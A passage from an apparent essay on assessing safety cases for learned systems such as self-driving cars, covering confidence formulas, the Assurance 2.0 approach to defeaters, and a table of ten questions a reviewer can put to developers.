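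Supporters can correctly reply that these formulas are poorly chosen, and that better ones can represent dependence and give a missing safeguard its proper weight. But someone has to choose the formula for each argument, and a plausible result doesn't show that the choice was right.

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue instead that no single number can express confidence in a case. Reviewers should first check that the argument is logically sound and that each piece of evidence is strong enough for its claim. They should also examine how thoroughly the developers searched for defeaters, and whether they recorded the remaining doubts and had good reasons to accept them. Bloomfield and Rushby still use probabilities to weigh evidence and to see how strongly it supports the claims. In the example of the 20 hazards, the unprotected hazard would make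 the argument unsound, whatever the average.

This is a better basis for a release decision, though it also relies on judgements that can be wrong, such as whether a defeater has been answered. Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation applies to it too. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers the original cases for older systems, without the accident records, and checking whether the method identifies the systems that later proved dangerous.

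The collision rate and the joint miss rate are worth calculating for the parked row because tests can show them to be wrong. A figure of "93% confidence" in the whole safety case would be much harder to check, and it could lead reviewers to overlook the one defeater that ought to stop the release.

### Ten questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put the following questions to the developers of any learned system that works in an open environment.

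| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Common sign of a weak answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as safe, and for whom? | Criteria fixed before the results, with harm broken down by group | One comparison with the average driver |
| Why did the search for hazards stop? | A stopping rule set in advance and a second team's independent list | "Our experts could not think of any more" |
| Which assumptions would do most damage if they failed? | A ranked register with owners, signs of failure and responses | A list of assumptions that nobody has updated since the design phase |
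| Does the simulator match the real world? | The same scenes run on a track, with detection times compared | Convincing images |
| Can one condition defeat several safeguards? | Joint test results and a rehearsal of a large disruption | Failure rates multiplied together |
| How much does the estimated failure rate depend on the model of the environment? | Separate estimates for several plausible models | One rate with a very narrow interval |
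| What happens outside the operational design domain? | Tests of sudden changes, including the fallback manoeuvre | A definition of the domain and nothing about enforcing it |
| Does the evidence apply to this software and this place? | Results by release and city, and tests repeated after each change | Total miles since the company was founded |
| What would make you restrict or stop the service? | Thresholds, a named person with authority, and past occasions when they used it | "We monitor safety continuously" |
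| Which doubts remain, and who accepted them? | A signed list with reasons and review dates | A case with no open doubts |
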